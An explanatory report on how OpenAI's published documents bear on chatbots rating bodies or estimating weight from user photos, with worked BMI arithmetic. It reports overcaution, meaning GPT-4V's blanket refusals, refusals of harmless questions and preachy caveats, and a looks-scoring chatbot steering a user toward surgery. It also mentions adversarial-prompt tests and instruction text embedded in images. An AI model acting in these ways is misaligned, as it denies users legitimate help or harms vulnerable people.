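# Developer rules on rating bodies and estimating weight from user photos

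## What users ask about their bodies, and which documents set the rules

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Chatbots built on them, including ChatGPT, have accepted photographs since 2023, and people now send photographs of themselves and ask how they look, what they weigh and how much body fat they have. The companies that develop the models have written rules relevant to these questions, in several kinds of document that serve different purposes and bind different parties.

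An adult might upload a full-length photo and ask, in one message, for a score out of ten, a weight estimate and a body-fat percentage. The reasons for answering or declining differ for each part of the request.

### What a chatbot can do with the photo

The least contentious request is to describe the person in a photo, for example as having short hair and a grey shirt and standing by a window. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, contains a good argument for allowing this. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, tried the model with blind and low-vision testers. They repeatedly asked about the visible characteristics of people they met and of people in their own pictures, including themselves, which a sighted person could learn from a glance or a mirror. OpenAI weighed this need against the risks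 of privacy violations and biased output, and began designing safeguards that would let the product describe people without naming them. Description can still be hard to separate from judgment. "Heavyset" describes a body just as "broad-shouldered" does, but many people would hear it as a judgment.

A body rating is a score or verdict on how attractive, fit or fat a body looks. No measurement could show that such a rating is correct. Republic World's *AI Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) and Futurism both describe users who upload photos and want an honest critique, but both relay the same Washington Post report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Some products exist only for this purpose. Vice's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You’ll Regret It* describes a customised version of ChatGPT that scores users' looks and suggests changes, from make-up to plastic surgery. It had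 passed 700,000 conversations, and one user got a reply saying he would never compete with "genetically superior guys" without surgery.

A body estimate is a number inferred from a photo, such as weight, body mass index or body-fat percentage. Unlike a rating, it has a right answer, which a scale or scan can measure. The newsletter Try This compared ChatGPT's estimate of one man's body fat with a DEXA scan, an X-ray method that measures fat, muscle and bone. It described the chatbot as "a bit more forgiving" than the scan and gave the trick nine out of ten for helpfulness. The example shows that people make this request, but a single case is almost no evidence of how accurate the estimates are.

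Adult BMI charts usually start the "overweight" category at 25, so a model that gives someone's BMI comes close to diagnosing them. OpenAI was wary of this early on. When it sampled traffic from its 2023 trial of GPT-4V, it looked for, among other things, users asking the model to infer someone's health from a picture. Medically trained testers also got inconsistent readings of medical images, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function. That conclusion does not automatically apply to later models.

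Models can also comment on people's bodies without being asked. When testers showed an early version of GPT-4V a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, it brought up body weight and body positivity. OpenAI (2025) discourages unprompted personal comments in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. In one of its examples, a user appears on video in traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes, and suggesting dishes to match the culture the outfit seems to imply counts as a violation. The same reasoning presumably applies to suggesting low-calorie dishes because a user has a large waist.

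### Whose body, how old, and who asked

Three facts about the situation change what a good answer looks like, and the photo alone may establish none of them.

One question is whose body the photo shows. It might be the user's, a former partner's or that of a stranger from Instagram, and the model has only the image and what the user says about it. Asking for a weight estimate gives up the privacy of the person in the photo, who may be the user or someone else, such as a colleague. The Model Spec prohibits the assistant from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, and OpenAI adds that what counts as private depends partly on context.

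OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists body image and disordered eating among the subjects that need extra care with users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI also said it would give an account the under-18 experience when it was not confident of the user's age. The adult in our example could therefore get an answer designed for a teenager until they verify their age. A parent with an adult account can also upload a picture of a child and get an answer designed for adults.

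The last factor is whether the user invited judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a roast, a request the model should generally prioritize over the milder default against abuse. By the same logic, the objection to unsolicited comment doesn't apply when a person asks for a blunt score, but that doesn't mean the score will help them. Hastings (2025), writing for the University of Colorado, describes body dysmorphic disorder as an obsessive focus on a perceived flaw that other people may not notice, and reports that many young people with this kind of fixation turn to ChatGPT for information and validation. For some of them, asking for a score may be part of the illness.

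### Which document binds whom

OpenAI publishes a system card, a model specification and a usage policy, which makes the division of labour fairly easy to see.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the risks it tested for and the safeguards it added. The card is not binding, but it is evidence of what the company looked for in one model at one date and how it responded to what it found. If a card describes refusals, users of that model could expect to encounter them, but they could infer little from it about a model released three years later.

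A model specification describes how a model should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no one can override them in a conversation. Next come system instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, then instructions from developers (the customers who build applications on the model), then those from users. Guidelines come last and are defaults that context alone can override. The rule against unprompted personal comments is a guideline, while the rule on private information is a root rule.

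The Spec is also a target. OpenAI says that it usually writes for a point up to three months in the future and that its released models do not yet fully match the text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for measuring the gap. OpenAI also revises the text, so a claim about what the Spec allows needs a date. The company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025, when it added its principles for teenagers, and in August 2026.

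People and companies that use OpenAI's services agree to its *Usage policies* (2026) and can lose access for breaking them. The version effective from 20 November 2026 forbids using the services to promote disordered eating or to shame minors for their body type or appearance. It also forbids evaluating or classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes".

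The wording of that last clause leaves it unclear whether it applies to our example. Read literally, it would cover an adult who asks for a score out of ten, since a score evaluates an individual by personal traits. But OpenAI put the clause under the heading of privacy, in a passage that opens with the privacy of others, and set it beside bans on facial-recognition databases and real-time biometric identification in public. It therefore seems more likely to be aimed at people who profile other people.

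The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. It applies to one product, and the user may never see it. OpenAI separates system messages, which it writes itself, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. The builder of a custom version of ChatGPT, such as the looks-scoring bot, can act as a developer. The builder's instruction to rate every face therefore overrides the user's wishes where they conflict, but not OpenAI's system and root rules. The builder must also follow the usage policy.

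A gap in any one of these documents settles little. In its usage policy, OpenAI warns that its rules do not replace legal, professional or ethical obligations, so a dietitian whose app guesses weights from photos cannot defend it by pointing out that the policy doesn't ban it. Where the Model Spec has no specific rule, the assistant should lean towards helping, because it should never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. But OpenAI says the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and omits some of its internal policy distinctions. If a system card includes no test on body weight, that means only that the company reported none. Where a system prompt doesn't address the subject, the model uses its defaults.

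An exchange can comply with the model's specification and still violate the usage policy, without the two documents contradicting each other. OpenAI gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should answer, although a thief could ask the same thing. OpenAI treats the thief's question as human misuse, which the usage policy covers, rather than a fault in the model. Similarly, an employer could upload job applicants' photos one at a time, present each as his own, and ask for a BMI. The model might follow its specification in every answer while the employer violates the policy with each upload.

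### Why a photo does not fix a weight

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Writing *m* for weight and *h* for height,

$$\text{BMI} = \frac{m}{h^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \text{BMI} \times h^2.$$

Suppose a model correctly judges from a photo that a person of unknown height has a BMI of 25. The person would weigh 72.3 kg (25 × 2.89) at 1.70 m tall, or 81.0 kg (25 × 3.24) at 1.80 m. That 10 cm difference in height changes the weight estimate by almost 9 kg, or about 0.9 kg per centimetre.

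A photo alone does not show a person's height, because a camera records proportions, not lengths. A taller person standing further back can fill the same part of the frame. A door or kitchen worktop in the background helps if its size is standard, but shoes and camera angle can distort the estimate. The magazine Hello! tried ChatGPT on people of known height. ChatGPT's estimate for one woman of 5 ft 6 in was 5 ft 8 to 5 ft 10, with a note that her heels and long dress made her look taller. Its estimate for another participant of the same height was 5 ft 5 to 5 ft 7, which was right. Two guesses are too few to establish the average error, but at a BMI of 25, overestimating a height of 5 ft 6 in by two to four inches adds between 4 and 9 kg to the weight estimate.

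The worked example understates the difficulty of estimating weight because it assumes that the photo reveals BMI, when at best a photo reveals shape. If two people have identical proportions and the same density, their weights are proportional to the cube of their heights, not the square. A person of 1.80 m with the same proportions and density as the person of 1.70 m and 72.3 kg would weigh about 85.8 kg. The gap is now 13.5 kg, and the BMI rises from 25 to 26.5, though both people would look the same in the frame.

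Body-fat percentage is a ratio, so in principle software can estimate it from a photo without a known scale, though it depends on tissue the camera cannot see. Business Insider's *This website estimates your body fat percentage with a single photo* describes a site that had users enter their height and weight with the photo, rather than estimating weight from the image. The company claimed a margin of error of 3 to 3.5 percent for its body-fat estimates.

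Weight could count as a visible trait, like hair length, since anyone can see roughly how large somebody is. It could also count as a sensitive trait, like age and race, which a photo may plausibly show but a developer may not want its model to state. Or it could be an ungrounded inference, a conclusion that the image and text do not justify. A model can simply describe a visible trait, but withholding a sensitive one is a decision about harm, however good the guess might be. With an ungrounded inference, the user can add information to support it. If the adult in our example types "I am 1.70 m tall" under the photo, that removes one large source of error, and a weight estimate is better supported.

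## What OpenAI's system cards say about judging people in images

The distinction between sensitive traits and ungrounded inferences comes from the system card for GPT-4V, which OpenAI published on 25 September 2023. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, but the card is still worth reading closely because OpenAI explained there in some detail what it did not want a model to conclude about a person from a picture, and later reused parts of that explanation.

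### What GPT-4V refused

OpenAI defined ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", meaning the image or the text sent with it. Its examples are questions about photographed people, such as "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" An answer to either could reinforce a bias or be wrong. Whether an inference about any subject is ungrounded depends on the evidence provided. A person's job can't be determined from most photos, but it can from a photo of a woman operating on a patient. OpenAI allowed for such exceptions by writing that these questions "typically" have no answer in the image alone.

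Before release, OpenAI asked outside experts to look for harmful behaviour in the model, a practice known as red teaming. When they made an early version choose between several options and then explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. Vague questions sent with a picture also caused problems. In OpenAI's example, the model was asked to advise the woman in a picture and began to discuss her body weight.

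That is the only mention of body weight in the card, and it is weak evidence of how OpenAI wanted GPT-4V to answer users who ask what they weigh. The picture was computer-generated, and the testers had asked for advice without naming a subject. OpenAI objected that the model had focused on a topic the prompt may not have intended. That objection would apply even if the model's comments about the woman's size had been accurate and kind. It doesn't apply when users ask about their own weight, because they have chosen the topic.

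OpenAI's remedy was much broader than the fault, because it had the model refuse all requests for ungrounded inferences about people. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped that later models might be able to answer questions about people "in low-risk contexts", which it did not define. Asking whether your tie matches your shirt would presumably qualify. Asking about your own weight is a less clear case, because no one else's privacy is at stake but the answer may hurt you.

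At launch, GPT-4V refused three kinds of request about people in images:

- identity, which covers asking who someone is or whether two pictures show the same person
- sensitive traits, with age and race as the examples
- ungrounded inferences, which OpenAI described here as conclusions about traits "not visually present"

These passages do not mention weight, body shape or attractiveness. They also make no exception for users who send a photo of themselves.

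OpenAI used public collections of face photos to test whether GPT-4V could pick a person's gender, race and age from five options, and found similar accuracy for all three. It still had the model refuse most requests about sensitive traits, because even a tool that works equally well for every group can do harm, depending on where people use it. The card reports no equivalent test for body size, so it contains no evidence of how well GPT-4V could judge that.

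### How OpenAI trained the refusals

Requests to rate a person in a photo are hard to filter because the image and the text each look harmless on their own. The image may be an ordinary photo of a woman, and someone could ask "rate this out of ten" about a cake. OpenAI focused its extra training on prompts like this, where only the combination of text and image was risky.

OpenAI collected prompts from the red-team exercise that asked for ungrounded inferences, or unfounded conclusions about a person. People reviewed the prompts, and OpenAI used them to train the model to decline such requests. If a user sent a photo and asked "What is this person's personality type?", the model was supposed to answer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

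After this training, the model refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI did not state how many prompts the test contained, which limits what readers can conclude from the result. If a model fails none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That would be 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000.

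A model that refused every question about a person would also score 100%. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4V wrongly refused harmless questions, but it admitted at the end of the card that the model's refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect". GPT-4V could have wrongly refused to tell a user whether a jacket fitted them.

The style of the refusals was a bigger problem. OpenAI counted a refusal's style as correct only if it was concise. For ungrounded inferences, the share of refusals that met this standard rose from 7.5% to only 50% after training. This matters for someone who has just sent a photo of their body. If a model declines to guess their weight but then spends a paragraph on self-acceptance, they may well feel judged anyway.

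### Which class a question about weight fits

Weight is not a matter of identity, but comparing progress photos can raise the question of identity. Someone who sends two photos and asks whether they have lost weight needs the model to treat both as pictures of the same person. GPT-4V would refuse to establish that for itself, but the user has already told it that they are the person in both photos, so it only has to accept that.

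A question about visible size, such as "is this man overweight?", fits best among the sensitive traits. Like age, body size can be roughly estimated from a photo by a stranger, and hearing the estimate can hurt. OpenAI gave age and race as examples, not a complete list, so the category could include weight. The main argument against this reading is that OpenAI had just seen a model bring up weight without being asked and still did not add it to the examples.

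Estimating a person's weight in kilograms comes closer to an ungrounded inference, because a photo alone doesn't establish their height. But OpenAI's definition takes into account the text as well as the image, so a user who states their height removes part of the objection. The estimate is still uncertain, but the picture partly shows what is being estimated, so this is much more like guessing someone's age than their job. A stated height helps less with estimating body-fat percentage, which does not depend on scale.

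A score for attractiveness is the hardest to classify. A photo contains most of what a human judge of looks would use, but there is no fact for the score to be right about. One could argue that no evidence can then justify a score, which would make every rating ungrounded, or that a score is an opinion and so not an inference at all. OpenAI did not address this. Its closest example is the question of who is more dangerous, but whether someone is dangerous is a matter of fact, even though a photo doesn't show it.

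In 2023 OpenAI wanted GPT-4V to refuse most requests for sensitive traits and most requests for ungrounded inferences, so it made little practical difference which category a question fell into. A user who asked GPT-4V for their weight probably got a refusal either way, though OpenAI published no test of that question. The category matters more if a developer wants its model to answer questions about sensitive traits with a caveat and refuse only requests for ungrounded inferences.

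### The arrangement for blind users

OpenAI was already planning a way around its own caution in one product, Be My AI. Be My Eyes had built this tool with GPT-4V to describe photos that blind and low-vision users take with their phones. Nearly 200 people tested it between March and early August 2023. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

Be My Eyes received many impassioned comments from testers who wanted to know what people looked like. One tester wrote about getting descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. OpenAI made permission to describe people depend on the product, so the same question about the same photo could get a description in Be My AI and a refusal in ChatGPT.

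The comparison with what a sighted person sees in a mirror strongly supports describing a body but only weakly supports estimating its weight. A mirror would show a blind woman that her shirt is tight at the waist, so there is little reason for a model's description to omit that if she asks. But a mirror doesn't show weight in kilograms, and she would need a scale for that, as a sighted person does. OpenAI did not specify whether Be My AI would describe body size.

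Accuracy also matters more for blind users, because they can't check in a mirror if the model tells them they look heavy. Testers complained of basic errors, sometimes made with complete confidence, such as a menu item that did not exist, though they noticed improvement during the trial. Be My Eyes partly addressed the problem by letting users switch from the AI to a human volunteer. It also warned them not to rely on Be My AI for health matters, such as reading prescriptions.

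At the end of the card, OpenAI listed questions it still considered open, including whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from images of people at all, and whether visually impaired users should get special consideration.

### The GPT-4o definitions are about voices

GPT-4o, which followed in 2024, accepts text, images, audio and video, and can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) defines ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution. OpenAI wrote both definitions for conclusions about a speaker drawn from audio, so applying them to photos would be a mistake.

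In this card, an ungrounded inference is one about a speaker that "could not be determined solely from audio content". OpenAI's list includes race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence, criminal history and appearance (such as eye colour and attractiveness). Sensitive trait attribution covers traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks how intelligent a speaker is. If the user asks about accent, GPT-4o should give a hedged answer, such as that the speaker sounds British based on the audio.

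The 2024 GPT-4o card lists attractiveness as an ungrounded inference because a voice does not show what someone looks like. Eye colour is listed for the same reason, although a sharp colour portrait would show it. Race is an even clearer example, since OpenAI classified it as a sensitive trait in photos in the 2023 card and as an ungrounded inference from voices in the 2024 card. The GPT-4o card therefore does not show that OpenAI considers it ungrounded to rate someone's looks from a photo.

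The card's headline figure has the same limitation. OpenAI measured how often the model gave the right kind of response, and accuracy rose from 0.60 for an early version to 0.84 for the released one. The score combines two behaviours, refusing ungrounded questions and giving hedged answers to sensitive ones, and OpenAI gave no breakdown. If the test contained equal numbers of each type of question, GPT-4o could have scored 0.84 by refusing every ungrounded question and handling only 68% of the sensitive ones properly, or the other way round. The figure is for responses to voice input.

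For photos, OpenAI mostly relied on its earlier work. In a footnote to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated text and vision, updated the safeguards, and found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. The 2023 GPT-4V card therefore remained its most detailed published account of how a model should treat a picture of a person. The updated safeguards may have changed how GPT-4o handled such pictures, but the footnote gives no details.

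GPT-4o's hedged answers were a change from GPT-4V, which refused most questions about sensitive traits. GPT-4o answered comparable questions about a voice while signalling its uncertainty. If OpenAI applied the same approach to photos, and if weight counted as something a photo can plausibly show, a model could give a user a range in kilograms with a caveat. Nothing in the GPT-4o card indicates that OpenAI applied this approach to photos.

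### A test on photos in April 2025

OpenAI (2025) trained o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that work through a problem step by step before they answer, to refuse requests to identify a person from an image and requests for ungrounded inferences. Their system card, published eight months after the GPT-4o card, defines ungrounded inferences from photos in nearly the same words OpenAI used in 2023, with the same questions about danger and jobs.

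The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI also tested the older reasoning model o1 for comparison.

| Test on images of people | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identifying a person, adversarial prompts | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary prompts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial prompts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

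The models did well when users asked directly but less well on adversarial prompts, where o4-mini failed on almost one in five ungrounded-inference requests. These results don't show that OpenAI's models have got worse since GPT-4V scored 100% in 2023, because OpenAI did not say it had used the same prompts and gave no separate adversarial score for GPT-4V.

In this part of the card, OpenAI did not mention weight or attractiveness, or report a test on sensitive traits such as age. Going by the card alone, it now matters whether weight is classed as an ungrounded inference or a sensitive trait. A model trained to refuse ungrounded inferences has reason to decline to estimate weight from a photo alone, but less reason once the user states a height. The card has no rule on sensitive traits that would cover that case.

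The scores are also dated. In the web copy of the card, OpenAI marks the system as no longer in production.

### What later cards test instead

The o3 and o4-mini card appears to be the last of OpenAI's main model cards to report a test of what a model concludes about people in photos. Three months later, OpenAI introduced different image tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. These tests used combinations of text and images that OpenAI's policies disallow, and measured how often the model avoided giving an unsafe answer. They covered hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not judging how a person looks. ChatGPT agent scored between 0.979 and 0.995 in each category.

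OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) repeats the image tests used for ChatGPT agent and has no separate test for ungrounded inferences about people. Its long chapter on observed safety problems also includes tests of false claims, flattery, deception and health advice. OpenAI ran the same image tests for an October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations and again for GPT-5.1, where it found that the reasoning version had become worse at handling self-harm prompts with images.

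By April 2026, OpenAI's set of image tests had shrunk. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists image scores of 0.981 for hate and 0.987 each for extremism, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI said it had dropped the image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning because it measures those harms in its other tests of disallowed content. It did not explain why ungrounded inferences were also missing. No heading in the card's table of contents refers to judging people in images. The only evaluation listed under bias is "first person fairness", which in the o3 card meant checking whether a model answers users differently when their names are typically male or female.

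The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, continues the pattern. In the image section, OpenAI again used the tests from ChatGPT agent and found that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card mentions bodies elsewhere, in the section on users under 18. There OpenAI lists eating disorders and body-image risks among the areas where the model should apply age-appropriate limits. It also reports a test on eating disorders, but its description of the test does not mention photos.

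The self-harm category of the image tests may include some questions about bodies, such as a photo from someone who is starving themselves, sent with a request for a lower target weight. This is a guess, because OpenAI publishes the category names and scores for these tests but not the prompts. Even if the guess is right, the category would cover dangerous requests, not those from ordinary users who want to know roughly what they weigh.

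OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models released in July 2026, still lists identifying speakers and sensitive traits among the subjects that red-teamers tested. OpenAI published no score for either, so there is no newer score to compare with GPT-4o's 0.84.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several documents newer than Astra's card, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and a card for GPT-Live-1.1. This section therefore describes the pattern only up to September 2026.

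### Why the test may have gone

OpenAI may have dropped the test because it had become too easy. It gave that reason in the GPT-5 card when it announced that it would soon stop publishing its older test of disallowed content, on which recent models scored almost perfectly. o3's score of 0.99 on ordinary ungrounded-inference prompts fits this explanation, but the adversarial scores of 0.92 and 0.81 left plenty of room for improvement.

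A change in training seems a more plausible reason. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from outright refusals to safe completions, which give the part of an answer that is allowed. If a user sends a photo and asks for their weight, for example, the model might say that the photo alone is not enough, ask for their height, and explain how far off an estimate could be. That is a sensible response, but it could fail a test that accepts only refusals, even if it would pass one that penalizes only unsafe answers.

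The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. OpenAI justified safe completions mainly with subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where general information is harmless but detailed instructions may be dangerous. It did not mention photos of people or announce that the "low-risk contexts" it had hoped for in 2023 now existed. OpenAI may also still run the old test internally without publishing the results.

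There are other signs that OpenAI now worries more about unhelpful answers than it did with GPT-4V. For Astra, OpenAI reports refusals of harmless requests alongside safety scores, and finds that the model is less likely than earlier ones to refuse such requests or add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. The GPT-4V card had nothing comparable. OpenAI does not report this result separately for photos, but a long lecture in reply to a simple question about a user's body is the kind of answer it is trying to reduce.

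OpenAI judged GPT-4V unfit for any medical function, but two years later it presented health as one of GPT-5's strengths. It reported that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, where GPT-4o had scored 0%. It still warned that the models do not replace a medical professional and are not for diagnosis. The GPT-5 system card does not describe any of these conversations as including a photo of the user, so the score is not evidence that GPT-5 can judge a body from a photo.

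ChatGPT has answered some such questions since 2023. It estimated several people's heights for Hello! and a man's body fat for the newsletter Try This. A photo is about as good a basis for estimating height as for estimating weight.

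## What OpenAI's Model Spec says about adults who send photos of themselves

OpenAI no longer publishes tests of what its models infer about people in photos, so the Model Spec is now the best public evidence of what the company wants. The spec's list of reasons for declining a request has no entry for body ratings or weight estimates. Whether a model should give them depends on general rules about privacy, honesty, uncertainty and risk, and on which rule takes priority when two conflict.

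### Which edition applies

As of late August 2026, the newest revision in OpenAI's release notes is dated 18 August. According to the company's summary, it clarifies how models should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises, drops some guidance for older models, and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The only other revision listed since October 2025 added the Under-18 Principles, OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

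Neither summary mentions a change to how models treat adults' photos. Both mention small edits, so some relevant wording may have changed. The October 2025 text is probably still a good guide for adults, though two of the August changes could have a small effect. The new section on limits may give a model more reason to point out that a photo doesn't show height. The guidance on false premises could apply when a slim user writes that they are obviously obese and asks for a diet.

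The February and October 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* share much of their overview word for word. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put the February text in the public domain and said it planned to publish new versions on GitHub, which makes such comparisons easier.

In the February 2025 Model Spec, the top level of authority, called "platform", covered both the fixed rules and the system messages that OpenAI writes. That September, OpenAI split it into root rules, which apply in every conversation, and system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age. So OpenAI could let its models comment more on bodies in one product than in another without changing the root rules.

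OpenAI also changed its wording on how a model declines some requests, from "refusal or extra caution" in February to "refusal or safe completion" by October.

### Where weight and looks appear

OpenAI describes the Model Spec's "Stay in bounds" chapter as a "currently comprehensive snapshot" of the cases where a model should not fully comply. It covers weapons, private information, erotica, extremism and self-harm, among other subjects. In the October text, the chapter mentions body weight once, in an example about a user who wants to starve. It mentions a person's body in that example and in an answer about dizziness, and does not use the words "appearance" or "attractiveness".

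In the chapter's closest example to a requested body rating, a user introduces himself as a short and balding computer science professor and asks for a roast. The approved reply mocks his height and hairline, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. The example's title calls these "non-protected characteristics", to separate them from race, religion, disability and the other grounds covered by the rule against hateful content. So a model may say harsh things about a user's looks if asked. But someone who sends a photo and asks for a score may believe the answer, while the professor described himself in words and wanted to laugh.

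One could read the missing entry as permission, since OpenAI tells models never to refuse unless the chain of command requires it. This reading is less certain because OpenAI says in both the February and October editions that the public version "may not include every detail", though it adds that the text is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. The October edition also refers to detailed policies and to policies that are not public.

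The system cards give a reason to take this caveat seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained o3 and o4-mini to refuse ungrounded inferences about people in images. Six months later, "Stay in bounds" contained no such rule. OpenAI may have dropped the rule, or it may keep it in a more detailed policy. Either way, someone who read only the Model Spec would not know the rule had existed.

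OpenAI also warns in both editions that its production models do not fully reflect the text. In its 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new setting. For example, a model trained on many refusals about people in photos might keep refusing after OpenAI has relaxed the rule. Guo and Wolfe built their tests to find gaps like this.

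### Which rules a user can switch off

The level of a rule determines who can set it aside. These are the rules in the October edition that matter most for a photo of an adult:

| Rule | Level | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's privacy | Root | No one |
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | No one |
| Give information, not regulated advice | Developer | A developer, explicitly |
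| Do not lie, flatter or abuse | User | A developer or user, explicitly |
| Support users in mental health discussions | User | A developer or user, explicitly |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | A developer or user, even by implication |
| Avoid unprompted personal comments | Guideline | A developer or user, even by implication |

Implied permission is enough to override some of the model's defaults. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing, which is enough because avoiding swearing is only a guideline. Honesty is one level higher, so a model should not start flattering someone because they seem nervous about their photo. The user would have to ask for flattery explicitly, for instance by writing "just hype me up before my date".

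The model should take its instructions from what the user typed, not from text in the photo. If a screenshot from a fitness forum contains the words "rate this body out of ten", the model should treat those words as information about the picture.

### Comments nobody asked for

OpenAI illustrates the guideline against unprompted personal comments with three requests: a question about the weather, a request for homework help, and a request for dinner recipes from a user in traditional dress. In all three, the user is asking about something other than themselves. A model with access to a camera or microphone also picks up a lot about the user, and OpenAI doesn't want it to mention this without a reason.

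The guideline does not bar a rating or an estimate that the user asks for, but it can limit what the answer includes. If someone asks only whether a jacket fits, the model may need to mention that it pulls across the stomach, because that is part of the answer. Suggesting that the user lose a few kilos would be an unprompted comment, even though the user sent the photo and asked about their clothes.

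### Scores and estimates need different caveats

OpenAI's honesty rules apply to any score a model gives. OpenAI wants models to act as a "firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism of their ideas or work, and it rules out white lies. In one example, a user shares a haiku that ignores the usual syllable count, and a reply of pure praise fails because it does not mention this. OpenAI does not extend the example to looks, but a model that gave every user an eight out of ten would have the same fault.

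OpenAI also wants a model to frame an opinion as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about it. "I'm 80% sure you're a six" would imply that a better photo could settle the matter. It would be more honest to say that the score reflects one common standard and that other people would disagree. The model should state its assumptions too, such as whether it is rating a physique for muscle, leanness or general looks.

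In October 2025, OpenAI extended its root-level self-harm rule to delusions and mania. The rule tells models to acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. Its examples involve beliefs such as the idea that newscasters can read a viewer's thoughts. The rule doesn't mention body dysmorphic disorder, but its wording also seems to fit users with that disorder, who may want a low score as proof that they are repulsive.

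A question about someone's weight has a right answer, so the model should express uncertainty when it estimates one. When the model is unsure of a number, OpenAI asks it to use round figures, words such as "about" and, where appropriate, ranges. OpenAI's example is a question about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are fine, but "127" is a violation. An adult with a BMI of 25 who could be anywhere from 1.60 to 1.80 m tall would weigh between 64 and 81 kg, so "roughly 65 to 80 kg, depending on your height" would comply, while "73.4 kg" would be too precise. The model should not give a confidence percentage, such as 90%, unless the user asks for one.

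Whether to estimate at all is a harder question. OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A photo can't justify a confident answer about weight, so the choice is between a hedged estimate and none. Let *p* be the probability that the hedged estimate is right, *a* the benefit of a right estimate compared with no answer, and *b* the harm of a wrong one. The model should give the estimate when

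$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

OpenAI gives only the order, not values for *a* and *b*. For a user who is merely curious, the two might be about equal, and the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the user needs a weight to work out a drug dose, a mistake could do nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and *p* would have to exceed 0.9. A wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. For example, "between 50 and 120 kg" would be right for most adults but too wide to help them.

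Asking for the user's height is an obvious way to raise *p*, and OpenAI discusses when a model should ask before answering. Usually the model should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume the city in New York, list some colleges, and state that assumption. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing "ibuprofen" and replying "I can't answer that" are both violations. A weight estimate for a curious adult is more like the Rochester question, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user can correct the assumed height.

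OpenAI's rule on regulated advice is relevant to estimates of body mass index. On medical matters, OpenAI wants models to inform users without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. When a user reports dizziness on standing up, a model may explain the most likely cause and when to see a doctor, but saying "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. By analogy, a model should not look at a photo and declare someone obese. It could say that the person's BMI may be above 25 and that they can check with a scale and a tape measure. Nor should it give little more than a disclaimer, since OpenAI also marks as a violation a reply to an investment question that says little except that the model is not a licensed adviser.

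### What safe completion changes

OpenAI adopted safe completion as its refusal style in the September 2025 revision of the Model Spec. In the October version, it wrote that GPT-5 and later models tend to use safe completion rather than a hard refusal.

An example in both editions shows the change. A user asks a library assistant for the full text of a copyrighted children's story. In February the approved reply was a one-sentence apology. By October OpenAI had replaced it with a reply that declines to provide the full text but offers a summary of the key plot points, a list of characters or an analysis of the key themes. Hard refusals remain for malicious requests, such as asking how to multiply a dangerous pathogen.

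Under this method, a model that receives a photo works out what the user is trying to achieve, gives whatever part of the answer the rules allow, and says plainly what it has left out. A model that won't estimate body fat from a picture could still explain that photos don't show internal fat, describe how users can measure their waist, and offer to track that measurement over time. GPT-4V's stock reply to ungrounded questions, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", did none of this.

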